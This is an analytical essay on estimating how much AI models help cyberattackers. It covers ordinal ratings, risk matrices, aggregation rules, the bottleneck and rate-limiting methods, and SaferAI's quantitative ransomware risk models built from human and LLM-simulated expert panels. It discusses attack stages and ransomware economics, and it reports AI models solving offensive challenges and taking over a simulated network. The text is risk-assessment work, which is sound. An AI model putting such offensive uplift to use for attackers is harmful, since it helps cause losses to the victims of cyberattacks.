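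Cost is a sensible measure for attackers who can hire people or buy tools, but the analyst has to decide whose costs to count. Google asked its experts to estimate the cost of every stage for the same attacker, one of median skill working without AI. For a novice who couldn't write the exploit however long they spent, the baseline might instead be the price of buying one, but if nobody sells it, the saving has no obvious value.

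Time can mean labour or elapsed time. If an exploit would take a person 40 hours, and an agent works on it for 20 hours and a person checks it for half an hour, AI saves 39.5 hours of labour but only about 20 hours of elapsed time. The labour figure is more useful for predicting how many attacks a gang can carry out, and the elapsed time for deciding how fast defenders have to respond.

Probability of success shows where attackers have little room to improve, but only if the analyst defines what counts as an attempt. For the state group that already fools 10 recipients in 100, AI adds ten percentage points if an attempt is one message, but half a point if it is a whole campaign. The analyst also has to specify the effort involved, since attackers can often improve their chances by spending longer. One option is to estimate the chance of finishing each stage within eight hours, the limit in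 RAND's experiment. Another is to set the chance at, say, 50% and estimate the hours needed to reach it. Without an experiment, both estimates would be educated guesses.

Some kinds of help are hard to measure in any of these units. For example, evading detection on the first machine may save an intruder no time there and help only later, when defenders fail to interrupt the exfiltration. An analyst could credit that benefit to evasion or to exfiltration, but shouldn't count it in both.

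An analyst who has the figures can avoid some of these choices by publishing them. If the analyst reports "from 2 hours to 10 minutes" and "from 40 hours to 20" instead of rating both "significant", readers can work out the ratio or the hours saved, multiply by the number of emails they expect, and apply their own estimate of wages.

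## Can stage ratings be combined into one score?

Many readers want a single score for the whole attack, even when they have good figures for every stage. The obvious method is to number the rating levels and add up the numbers across stages.

Suppose an analyst rates two AI tools on a four-level ordinal scale at two stages, phishing and lateral movement. Tool A gets the lowest level for phishing and the highest for lateral movement. Tool B gets the second-highest level for both. If the analyst numbers the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, tool A scores 1 + 4 = 5 and tool B scores 3 + 3 = 6, so B looks more dangerous. If the analyst numbers them 1, 2, 3 and 10, A scores 11 and B still scores 6. Both numberings are valid because an ordinal scale only specifies the order of the levels, so the ratings don't determine which tool has the higher total.

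More natural numberings can have the same effect as the second one, which looks contrived. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several ways to number the same levels, including one that doubles each time. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, tool A leads by 9 to 8.

Measurement theorists have a general test for such claims, which *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* traces to Patrick Suppes's 1959 work. A statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true under every change to the numbers that the scale allows. "Tool A is ahead at lateral movement" passes this test, but "Tool B has the higher total" does not. If one tool rated at least as high as the other at every stage and higher at one or more, it would have the higher total under any numbering the scale allows.

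Some philosophers think the usual ban on arithmetic with ordinal ratings is too strict. Larroulet Philippi argues in *On Measurement Scales* that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse and should depend on what researchers believe about the scale. An analyst may know something about the distances between levels without knowing that they are equal. In the example, B leads if the gap between the third and fourth levels is smaller than the gap between the first and third, so an analyst with good reason to believe this can put B ahead.

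### Criticism of risk matrices

Safety engineers have argued for years about the same problem with the risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high, so the table turns two ratings into one.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. If more severe hazards tend to be rarer, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random.

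A risk matrix can give the higher rating to the less risky of two hazards. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The matrix rates a hazard "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 is rated low, and its risk (likelihood times severity) is about 0.20. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.8 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.08.

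Krisper repeats a more concrete example from Cox's paper, in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the first would arguably be rated medium and the second high, although the first leaks 52.5 pounds a week. Cyberattacks probably have the pattern that causes this misranking, since phishing is common and usually cheap for the victim, while the takeover of a whole network is rare and expensive.

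Hubbard and Evans made a broader case against judgemental scoring in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010). The blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports Hubbard's finding that 75% of responses on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. If ratings cluster this way, most of the scale gets little use, and a rater who changes one case from 3 to 4 can move it above a large share of the other cases.

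In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested how much this matters in practice by building a matrix for 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, so Cox's condition held. The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, though its low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four artificial cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to start discussions but not to make decisions. The study shows that Cox's problem can be mild, but 12 infections are too few to show that it usually is.

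Another reply is to improve the numbers on the axes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. When each level stood for a much larger quantity than the one below, readers compared risks better with labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than with 1 to 5. In Britain's National Risk Register, for example, each likelihood category covers a range about five times as high as the last. If each level of AI help were also five times the one below, tool A would lead by 126 to 50, but assessors would have to establish that ratio before choosing the labels.

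### Sum, product, maximum and minimum

An analyst who has settled on numbers still has to choose an aggregation rule, the rule that turns several ratings into one score. The common rules answer different questions:

| Rule | A question it can answer | Leader with 1, 2, 3, 4 | Leader with 1, 2, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | How much work does AI save over the whole attack? | B (6 to 5) | A (11 to 6) |
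| Product | How likely is the whole attack to succeed? | B (9 to 4) | A (10 to 9) |
| Maximum | How much does AI help at the stage where it helps most? | A (4 to 3) | A (10 to 3) |
| Minimum | How much does AI help at the stage where it helps least? | B (3 to 1) | B (3 to 1) |

Adding stage ratings requires a common unit, such as hours or pounds, and multiplying them requires probabilities. Taking the maximum or minimum uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering them in the same order doesn't change how tools rank. Both rules still assume that a level means the same thing at each stage. If "significant" help with phishing is less useful to an attacker than "minimal" help with lateral movement, ranking tools by their minimum can select the wrong one. The workshop at University College London combined two of the rules by adding scores in pairs and taking the smaller sum.

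Adding levels is a sound way to combine ratings in one case, when each additional level multiplies the attacker's chance of success at a stage by the same factor. Adding the levels is then the same as multiplying the factors. For example, an organisation could define level 1 as doubling the chance, level 2 as quadrupling it and level 3 as multiplying it by eight. A level 1 at one stage and a level 3 at another would add up to level 4, making the whole attack 16 times as likely to succeed. The scheme doesn't work at stages where attackers already succeed most of the time, because doubling a 90% chance would take it above 100%.

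Anthropic adds the three parts of its risk score, and Guru and colleagues explain why. The traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. That is reasonable for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but Anthropic wanted to know which users and techniques deserve the most attention from defenders, and it often has to decide with incomplete information. Guru and colleagues describe a case in which someone with clear malicious intent has used Claude to build working malware, but investigators have found no victim. Adding the parts keeps this case visible, when multiplying them would have given the person a score of zero.

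Guru and colleagues concede that adding the ratings produces a score that doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Addition also lets a high rating on one part offset a low rating on another, so a skilled criminal can score highly with little help from Claude. This does little harm in a queue of cases that investigators will look at anyway, but it would be a serious fault in an estimate of how much AI helps attackers.

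### A five-stage attack

If the question is whether an attack will succeed, the product is the natural rule. Take a hypothetical intrusion with five stages, whose chances of success are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Each figure is conditional, meaning that it gives the chance of passing a stage for attackers who have passed all the earlier ones. The chance of completing the attack is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.0243, or about 2.4%.

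Suppose AI adds 0.4 to the chance of success at one stage. If it raises the second stage from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance of success is multiplied by 1.8 and reaches 4.4%. If it raises the third from 0.2 to 0.6, the overall chance is multiplied by 3 and reaches 7.3%. An analyst who rated AI's help by the added probability would give both improvements the same rating.

At most, AI can make success at a stage certain, which multiplies the attack's overall chance of success by one divided by that stage's current chance. This factor is 5 at the third stage, the bottleneck in this attack, but only 1.1 at the first or last.

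Credit is hard to divide between stages because the effect of improving one stage depends on the others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines uplift as the chance of overall success with AI divided by the chance without it, then uses Shapley values to attribute uplift to stages. A Shapley value is a contribution's average effect over all the orders in which the contributions could be added. If AI improves both the second and third stages of the example, the chance of overall success rises from 2.4% to 13.1%. Improving the second stage adds 1.9 percentage points if it comes first but 5.8 if the third stage is already easier, for an average of 3.9. The third stage's average is 6.8. The value of AI's help with phishing, for example, can therefore triple because a model improves at another stage, and a rating for phishing alone would not reflect that.

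The product is also wrong if the figures aren't conditional on the earlier stages. For example, if half the attackers in a two-stage attack are experts who pass each stage 90% of the time, and half are novices who pass each 10% of the time, the average pass rate is 50% at both stages. Multiplying these rates gives 25%, but 41% of attackers get through both stages, because most of those who reach the second are experts. Tests that start a model afresh at each stage can have a similar problem, since they don't show whether noisy activity at an earlier stage would have alerted the defenders.

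*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of the probability of taking over a company's network, and they differ by a factor of about seven. Multiplying its stage-by-stage probabilities gives 0.084, while its estimate based on results from AISI's simulated network with Claude Mythos Preview is 0.60. The paper calls the gap an open modelling question and uses 0.60 in its main calculations. That figure is probably too high for a real company, because the simulated attack starts after the initial break-in and meets no active defenders. The 0.084 figure could be too low if the multiplication leaves out the ways attackers recover from failure.

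### Retries, skipped stages and other routes

Attackers who fail at a stage can often try again. If the attackers in the five-stage example get three independent tries at the third stage, their chance of passing it rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, and the total rises from 2.4% to 5.9%. AI help that raises the chance per try from 0.2 to 0.6 then multiplies the total by 1.9, compared with 3 when attackers get only one try, because the extra tries had already raised their chance of passing.

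Repeating the whole attack makes an even bigger difference. An attacker who tries it on 50 similar companies has a 71% chance of at least one success. These figures assume that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. But if an exploit fails because the company has fixed the flaw, running it again won't help, and each attempt could set off an alarm.

Attackers can also skip stages. If the first two stages of the example are delivering a phishing message and getting someone to open it, a group that buys a stolen password doesn't need either. Its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 5.4%, and better phishing wouldn't change it. An analyst has to leave those stages out or count them as certain. Entering zero because AI gave no help there would make the attack look impossible.

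When there are several routes, the analyst should multiply the stage probabilities along each route and compare the results. Suppose an unpatched server gives the same attackers a second route, with a 6% chance of overall success. If they have time for only one route, they will choose the server over phishing, which has a 2.4% chance. An AI tool that raises the phishing route to 4.4% doesn't help them, because the server is still the better choice. A tool that raises it to 7.3% does help, but it raises their best chance only from 6% to 7.3%, a factor of 1.2, even though the phishing route improved by a factor of 3. Likewise, defenders gain little by blocking one route if another is nearly as good.

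### Google DeepMind's bottleneck method

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind work with costs instead of probabilities. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills. They compare their approach to how economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a representative basket of goods.

The researchers selected seven typical attack chains with the help of the 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. These are phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system with traffic until it stops working), interception of other people's communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks that use unknown flaws. For each chain, the researchers look for bottlenecks, test whether a model can get through them, and aim to convert the results into a "cost differential score".

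To check their choice of bottlenecks, they used the ten Google experts' estimates of what it would take to repeat 13 past attacks, which included Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, the experts gave ranges for the days of labour and the direct expenses. The researchers converted the labour to money using a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that took at least 10% of the total:

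| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The paper describes at least some of these averages as covering only the attacks in which the stage was a bottleneck. That can't be right for the last four rows, where the shares are below 10%, because a bottleneck takes at least 10% by definition. The shares add up to about 100%, so they are more likely averages over all the attacks. The averages are also sensitive to single cases. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

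The stage costs can be added because money is on a ratio scale. If AI made installation free, the average attack would become about 3% cheaper. Halving the cost of weaponization would save about 18% and make reconnaissance the most expensive stage, at about 23% of the new total. The analysis therefore needs to be repeated whenever models improve.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges covering the bottleneck skills, with up to 30 commands allowed per challenge. It often used commands with the wrong syntax, fell back on generic strategies or got stuck in loops. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities by themselves. Far stronger models have since appeared, but the method doesn't depend on that conclusion.

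Gemini did best at operational security, which Rodriguez and colleagues associate mainly with installation and command and control. Experts estimated that these are the two cheapest stages, together making up less than 10% of the cost. Someone who looked only at the test results would therefore worry most about the help that saved attackers the least money. The researchers emphasise AI's potential in evasion, and they may be right if the value of that help lies in avoiding detection, which estimates of labour and expenses don't measure.

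The weakest step in the method is converting test results to costs. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges doesn't necessarily cut the cost of malware by 30%. It might save nothing if a person has to check every attempt, or nearly everything if a failed attempt costs a few pence and the attacker can immediately see which one worked. Rodriguez and colleagues publish solve rates and a heatmap of potential cost reductions by stage, but getting from the solve rates to the cost reductions is a matter of judgement.

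### Rate-limiting steps

A stage can take up most of an attack's budget without limiting how many attacks happen. Suppose an exploit costs £6,000 to write and finding a contact at each victim costs £10. In an attack on one company, the exploit accounts for nearly all the cost. In a campaign against 1,000 companies, the exploit still costs £6,000, but finding the contacts costs £10,000.

The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* argues that if attackers carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000. One possibility is a rate-limiting step, a stage that gets much harder the more often attackers do it. For example, the institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes someone who hijacks devices for a botnet and eventually runs out of easy ones. The other possibility is a "thermostatic effect", a response to the overall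 volume of attacks, such as a police crackdown or victims becoming harder to fool.

The institute concludes that an advance in AI will greatly increase the number of attacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, it doesn't help defenders as much, and no important thermostatic effect is holding attackers back. For example, the institute expects little growth in denial-of-service attacks that simply flood a network, because AI doesn't create the hijacked devices or the profitable, unprotected victims that attackers need. It expects more attacks that imitate real visitors to a website, because a model can adapt each attack to its target.

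The Golden Gate Institute praises DeepMind's framework as far more comprehensive and detailed than its own, but criticises it for leaving out the balance between attack and defence and "softer" skills such as money laundering. Laundering can limit how much a gang earns from its attacks. If a gang that uses AI agents can rob six companies a month but its launderer can handle the proceeds of only two, better hacking won't bring in more money. Neither the kill chain nor ATT&CK has a stage for laundering, so no combination of their stage ratings would show this limit.

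The requirement that AI help with *all* the rate-limiting steps suits fixed limits like the launderer's capacity, where the smallest limit determines the result. It is too strict for stages that only lower the chance of success. In the five-stage attack, improving the second stage alone multiplied successes by 1.8, although the third remained the bottleneck. The institute's estimates of what AI can do are also dated. It thought that agents trained specifically for lateral movement might automate only part of it and that full automation would require human-level AI, but in 2026 general-purpose models took over AISI's undefended network.

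### Attacks that need no bottleneck removed

Some attacks were cheap and easy before AI. For example, a fraudster can email a clerk and ask for a supplier's payments to go to a new account, without using malware or entering the network. DeepMind's method still finds a bottleneck in such an attack, because if seven stages share the cost, at least one must account for 14% or more. That stage may cost only £3 of a £20 fraud, too little to have held anyone back. The institute's approach works better here because it looks for whatever limits the number of frauds. AI should increase that number if the limit is the time it takes to correspond with victims, but not if the fraudsters have already written to every company worth defrauding.

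Both approaches work less well when AI's help is spread across every stage. An intruder may not need any rare skill to break into one of Murphy and Stone's "trailing-edge" organisations. Suppose the £3,000 cost that kept a gang from attacking the pump maker for an expected £1,000 was spread evenly over seven stages. If AI cuts the cost of every stage by 70%, the attack costs £900 and becomes worth doing. DeepMind's rule would label all seven stages as bottlenecks, which gives a defender no reason to start with any particular one. The institute's search for a rate-limiting step would also fail if no single stage was limiting the number of attacks. The total cost was holding attackers back, so adding up the stage costs gives the right answer here.

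AI can also increase the damage from attacks without making them cheaper or more numerous. A gang that already breaks into ten companies a month might use a model to find the most embarrassing documents stolen from each one and demand twice the ransom. The number of attacks and their chance of success would stay the same, so an analyst would need a separate estimate of the loss per attack to see the difference.

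## Do numerical estimates solve these problems?

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate the loss per attack as well as the other factors in its risk models. In December 2025, its researchers and co-authors from RAND, Irregular and other institutions published nine of these models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each estimates how much a particular kind of cyberattack costs its victims worldwide in a year, and how that amount changes when attackers use AI.

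### Nine attacks and one formula

Each risk model combines an attacker, a type of victim and a method. The attackers range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a leading state's top cyber unit, which steals missile designs. Between them are criminals who steal and sell passwords, hold data to ransom or flood websites with traffic, and state groups that cut off electricity. The researchers left out attacks where they expected AI to be of negligible help. Their finding that AI increases the harm in most of the nine scenarios is therefore weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

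All nine use the same formula:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers divide an attack into ATT&CK stages and multiply the chances of passing each one to get the chance of success, as in the five-stage attack above. They include a stage only if failing at it would ruin the attack and no other stage already accounts for it. For example, the ransomware scenario has no separate entry for defense evasion, because a gang that gets caught also fails at the stage it was attempting.

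### Ransomware against a small company

The ransomware scenario concerns gangs of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. Each gang is an "affiliate", meaning that it rents its malicious software from a larger criminal group. It breaks in through an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing system, steals data, encrypts the victim's files and demands payment. Its victims have 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10–50 million.

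The researchers first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, a later study that repeated the exercise with language models, give the ransom figure in the last row:

| Factor | Baseline (5th to 95th percentile, where given) |
|---|---|
| Gangs that carry out this attack | 10 (1 to 40) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) |
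| Initial access succeeds | 60% |
| Execution succeeds | 50% |
| Privilege escalation succeeds | 70% |
| Lateral movement succeeds | 65% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) succeeds | 80% |
| Victim pays | 30% |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $550,000 |

The five technical stages have a combined chance of success of 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80, or 11%. The researchers use about 10%, presumably because other stages, such as discovery, can occasionally fail. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would then break into 200 companies a year, and 60 of those companies would pay a total of $33 million in ransoms. This rough calculation leaves out the victims' recovery costs, which the risk model also includes.

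The inputs are partly guesswork. The researchers assumed 700 affiliates, about 200 of which are gangs of this size. They estimated that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of that group break in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. Their sources disagreed about how many gangs both steal and encrypt data, and they chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure.

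For the number of attempts a year, they calculated 150 from the gang's working time, 350 from the number of known victims, and 400 from how often a gang would need to get paid to stay motivated. They settled on 200. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, so the estimates of the number of attempts and the chance of success aren't independent.

The $550,000 ransom is also questionable, because the scenario describes the gang as aiming for an average of about $100,000. Using the lower figure would cut the total from $33 million to $6 million. But readers can see these choices and change them, which they can't do with the NCSC's table.

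### Estimates for a hypothetical AI model

The researchers then asked experts to estimate the same factors for attackers with unrestricted access to an AI model of a given ability. They defined ability by the hardest task the model could solve in one of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the model should solve the hardest task more than nine times in ten and mostly fail at anything harder.

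Lorenz and Fritz report that, for an AI that could solve the hardest task in the study, the experts' median estimates were 30 gangs and 400 attempts per gang. The median ransom in the first round was $750,000. If nothing else changed, the gangs would collect $270 million a year, about eight times the baseline. If AI also raised the chance of success at each technical stage by ten percentage points (an invented figure), the combined chance would roughly double, and the total would be about $560 million.

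A single total doesn't show how unsure the experts were, so the researchers used Monte Carlo simulation. They turned each expert's best guess and range for a factor into a probability distribution. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. The results of many repetitions show how widely the annual harm could vary.

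The computer takes all the values in each run from the same expert because an expert who expects more gangs may also expect more attempts per gang. Suppose one expert estimates 30 gangs and 400 attempts per gang, and another estimates 100 gangs and 1,000 attempts per gang. Their totals are 12,000 and 100,000 attempts, which average 56,000. Mixing their answers at random would lower the average to 45,500 and make the experts seem to agree more than they do.

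### The nine experts

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study with two rounds of estimates. In each round, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. Between rounds, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

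The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's ability. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit.

The experts disagreed partly about what holds criminals back. Several thought the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation wasn't technical. The criminal group LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to reuse old ransomware code and work without a larger group. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that was good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

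An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has reason to give a wider range. To test whether experts did so, the researchers correlated the width of each expert's ranges with how far the expert's best guesses were from the average. The correlations averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts' ranges barely reflected how much they differed from their colleagues. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Giving the same estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who thinks the barrier is a deposit has no reason to expect a better hacking model to lower it.

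In the simulation based on the human experts' estimates, the mean annual harm was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual results, because a minority of very high results greatly raised it. A policymaker who saw only the mean might think most results were near it.

### Language models in place of experts

The nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, so the researchers asked human experts for estimates in only one, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

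The researchers tried both methods on the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' estimated increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The language model also sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable AI, which contradicts the statement in its instructions that an AI able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. The researchers suggest that the model may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than they did when they ranked them.

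Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with panels of simulated experts based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Their study isn't fully independent, because Mario Fritz is also a co-author of the SaferAI paper. For an AI that can solve the hardest task, the final medians were:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
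| Attempts in total (the two medians multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's estimates are reasonably close to the human experts', but Claude Opus 4.1 estimates 19 times as many attempts as GPT-5.1. The models' written reasons don't explain the gap, since both include the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and the capacity of the groups that rent out ransomware. SaferAI found that a language model underestimated quantities compared with human experts, but Opus 4.1 overestimated them, so no simple correction would work for every model.

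Adding simulated specialists doesn't help much either, because five specialists simulated by one language model are more like one expert than a panel of five. In the first round, estimates from different specialists simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same specialist simulated by different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points.

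The great advantage of simulated experts is that researchers can easily rerun them. The GPT-5.1 run cost about $11 and took 11 minutes, whereas a human Delphi study takes weeks or months. A company could run several language models, find the factors on which their estimates differ most, and spend its budget for human experts on those.

### Which factors drove the increase

With the best AI available in late 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts expected AI to help with personalised emails and research on targets. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies.

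The researchers attribute the two decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other cause is a statistical artefact. For quantities, the researchers use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

If the number of gangs runs from 1 to 40 and 10 is most likely, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks that AI makes no difference might keep 10 as the best guess but narrow the range to between 7 and 13. The mean then falls to (7 + 4 × 10 + 13) / 6 = 10, and estimated harm drops by 26%. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so readers shouldn't take the two decreases as evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

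The factor in the formula that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but of the four, the number of attempts never contributed most. The researchers calculate each factor's share using Shapley values based on logarithms, so the order of the improvements doesn't matter. In the ransomware calculation that reached $560 million, the number of gangs tripled, attempts doubled, the chance of success rose 2.08-fold and the ransom rose 1.36-fold. The number of gangs is therefore credited with ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 2 + ln 2.08 + ln 1.36), or 39%, of the increase.

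The paper's summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the attack stages where AI helps most. Its detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varies a lot between scenarios, and the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios come only from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results aren't strong evidence for ranking the stages.

### Units and uncertainty

Numerical estimates avoid several faults of verbal ratings. If an expert raises the estimated chance of successful lateral movement from 65% to 75%, readers know the baseline, the attacker, the kind of victim, the size of the change and how unsure the expert is. Multiplying the chances of passing successive stages also has a clear meaning, unlike adding up ratings such as "minimal" and "significant".

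A number can still be ambiguous. In the worksheet for the ransomware study, the researchers gave a 30% chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000, then asked for the mean ransom across successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, as the researchers intended. In each of Lorenz and Fritz's two simulated panels, four of the five specialists instead started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000. The risk model already has a step for whether the victim pays, so their answer would count the 30% twice and make the total ransom 3.3 times too low.

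Discussion made the mistake worse. One specialist simulated by Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly started from the full payment and estimated $575,000, but lowered the estimate to $275,000 after learning that it was an outlier. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated specialist's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. An analyst who wrote "minimal uplift" for ransoms could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

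### Benchmark scores and real attacks

Critics of the method doubt that solving benchmark tasks shows how useful an AI is to real attackers. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, yet invoice fraud by email had the largest estimated increase at late-2025 AI capability. Many of the human experts also found it hard to estimate the chance that a victim pays from an AI's ability to solve a hacking puzzle.

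The researchers acknowledge the problem and would prefer controlled experiments that compare attackers with and without AI, but these are expensive, impractical for state espionage and limited to AI that already exists. Those are fair reasons to use benchmarks when thinking about future models, but weaker ones for models that people already use, since experiments like RAND's and tests like AISI's are closer to real attacks than benchmarks are.

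Even converting an AI's actual score into one of the experts' levels takes some improvisation. The best agent on BountyBench in late 2025, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, found the flaws in 5 of 47 tasks. The researchers had ranked the tasks by difficulty, and the ranks of these five were 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

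The human experts had given estimates for only five BountyBench tasks, so the researchers had to choose the hardest of those that ranked below number 14. They chose "librechat" and gave its rank as 13, but their table of selected tasks gives it as 16. If 16 is correct, they should have chosen task number 3 under their rule, and the experts' estimate for late-2025 AI refers to a more capable AI than the rule allows.

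Cybench has also become too easy. The researchers chose it partly because the AI models of the time couldn't solve all of its tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55%. By March 2026, the leaderboard that Lorenz and Fritz used listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 93%. Under one of the researchers' conversion rules, that score puts Opus 4.6 at the highest or second-highest level in the study, depending on whether two extra tasks count. At least for the factors that depend on Cybench, the risk model gives the same estimates for a model that just reaches the highest level as for a far more capable one such as GPT-6 Astra.

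The best score for finding flaws on BountyBench's leaderboard was still 12.5% in December 2025, from the same Codex agent. The leaderboard lacked results for newer models, so the low score isn't evidence that the tasks are hard for current AI or that it has more room to improve on them. SaferAI plans to add other evidence, including tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents.

### One large estimate or many small ones

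Some critics would rather show experts everything known about a new AI model and ask directly how much annual damage it will cause. Experts could then account for effects that the formula leaves out. For example, more criminals will take up ransomware if it becomes more profitable, and companies will spend more on security if losses grow. The SaferAI risk models keep defences constant and treat the main factors as independent.

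In an invented example, ten established gangs succeed in 10% of their attempts, and AI attracts 20 new gangs that succeed in 4%. If all the gangs make the same number of attempts, the average success rate is 6%. If the experts estimate the number of gangs correctly but base the success rate on the established gangs alone, the risk model will overestimate the number of victims by two-thirds.

Small errors can also compound. If each of the nine baseline numbers in the ransomware table were 20% too high, the result would be too high by a factor of 1.2⁹, or about five. Errors compound this way when the numbers share a bias, whereas random errors would partly cancel.

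SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that older research on expert judgement supports splitting a question up. If experts estimate total damage directly, each may imagine a different attack, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. Separate estimates also show where the harm comes from, which defenders need to know to reduce it. The critics answer that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how the parts fit together, and that the researchers' choice of formula then matters more than the experts' answers.

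The researchers concede that multiplying many estimates may lose whatever accuracy they gain from asking narrow questions, and they haven't compared the two methods. The critics have a good case if someone wants only the total, because feedback between attackers and defenders could easily change it more than a modest error at one stage would. A defender choosing between better backups and a more segmented network needs the separate estimates, even if the total is unreliable. SaferAI would like to use both methods and check one against the other.

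### Checking the estimates

Lorenz and Fritz did test language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the models estimate it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, much better than guessing the mean of the other scores. However, the ranges that the simulated specialists gave contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The test is also much easier than the real task, because benchmark scores are far more closely related to each other than to the number of gangs that will take up ransomware.

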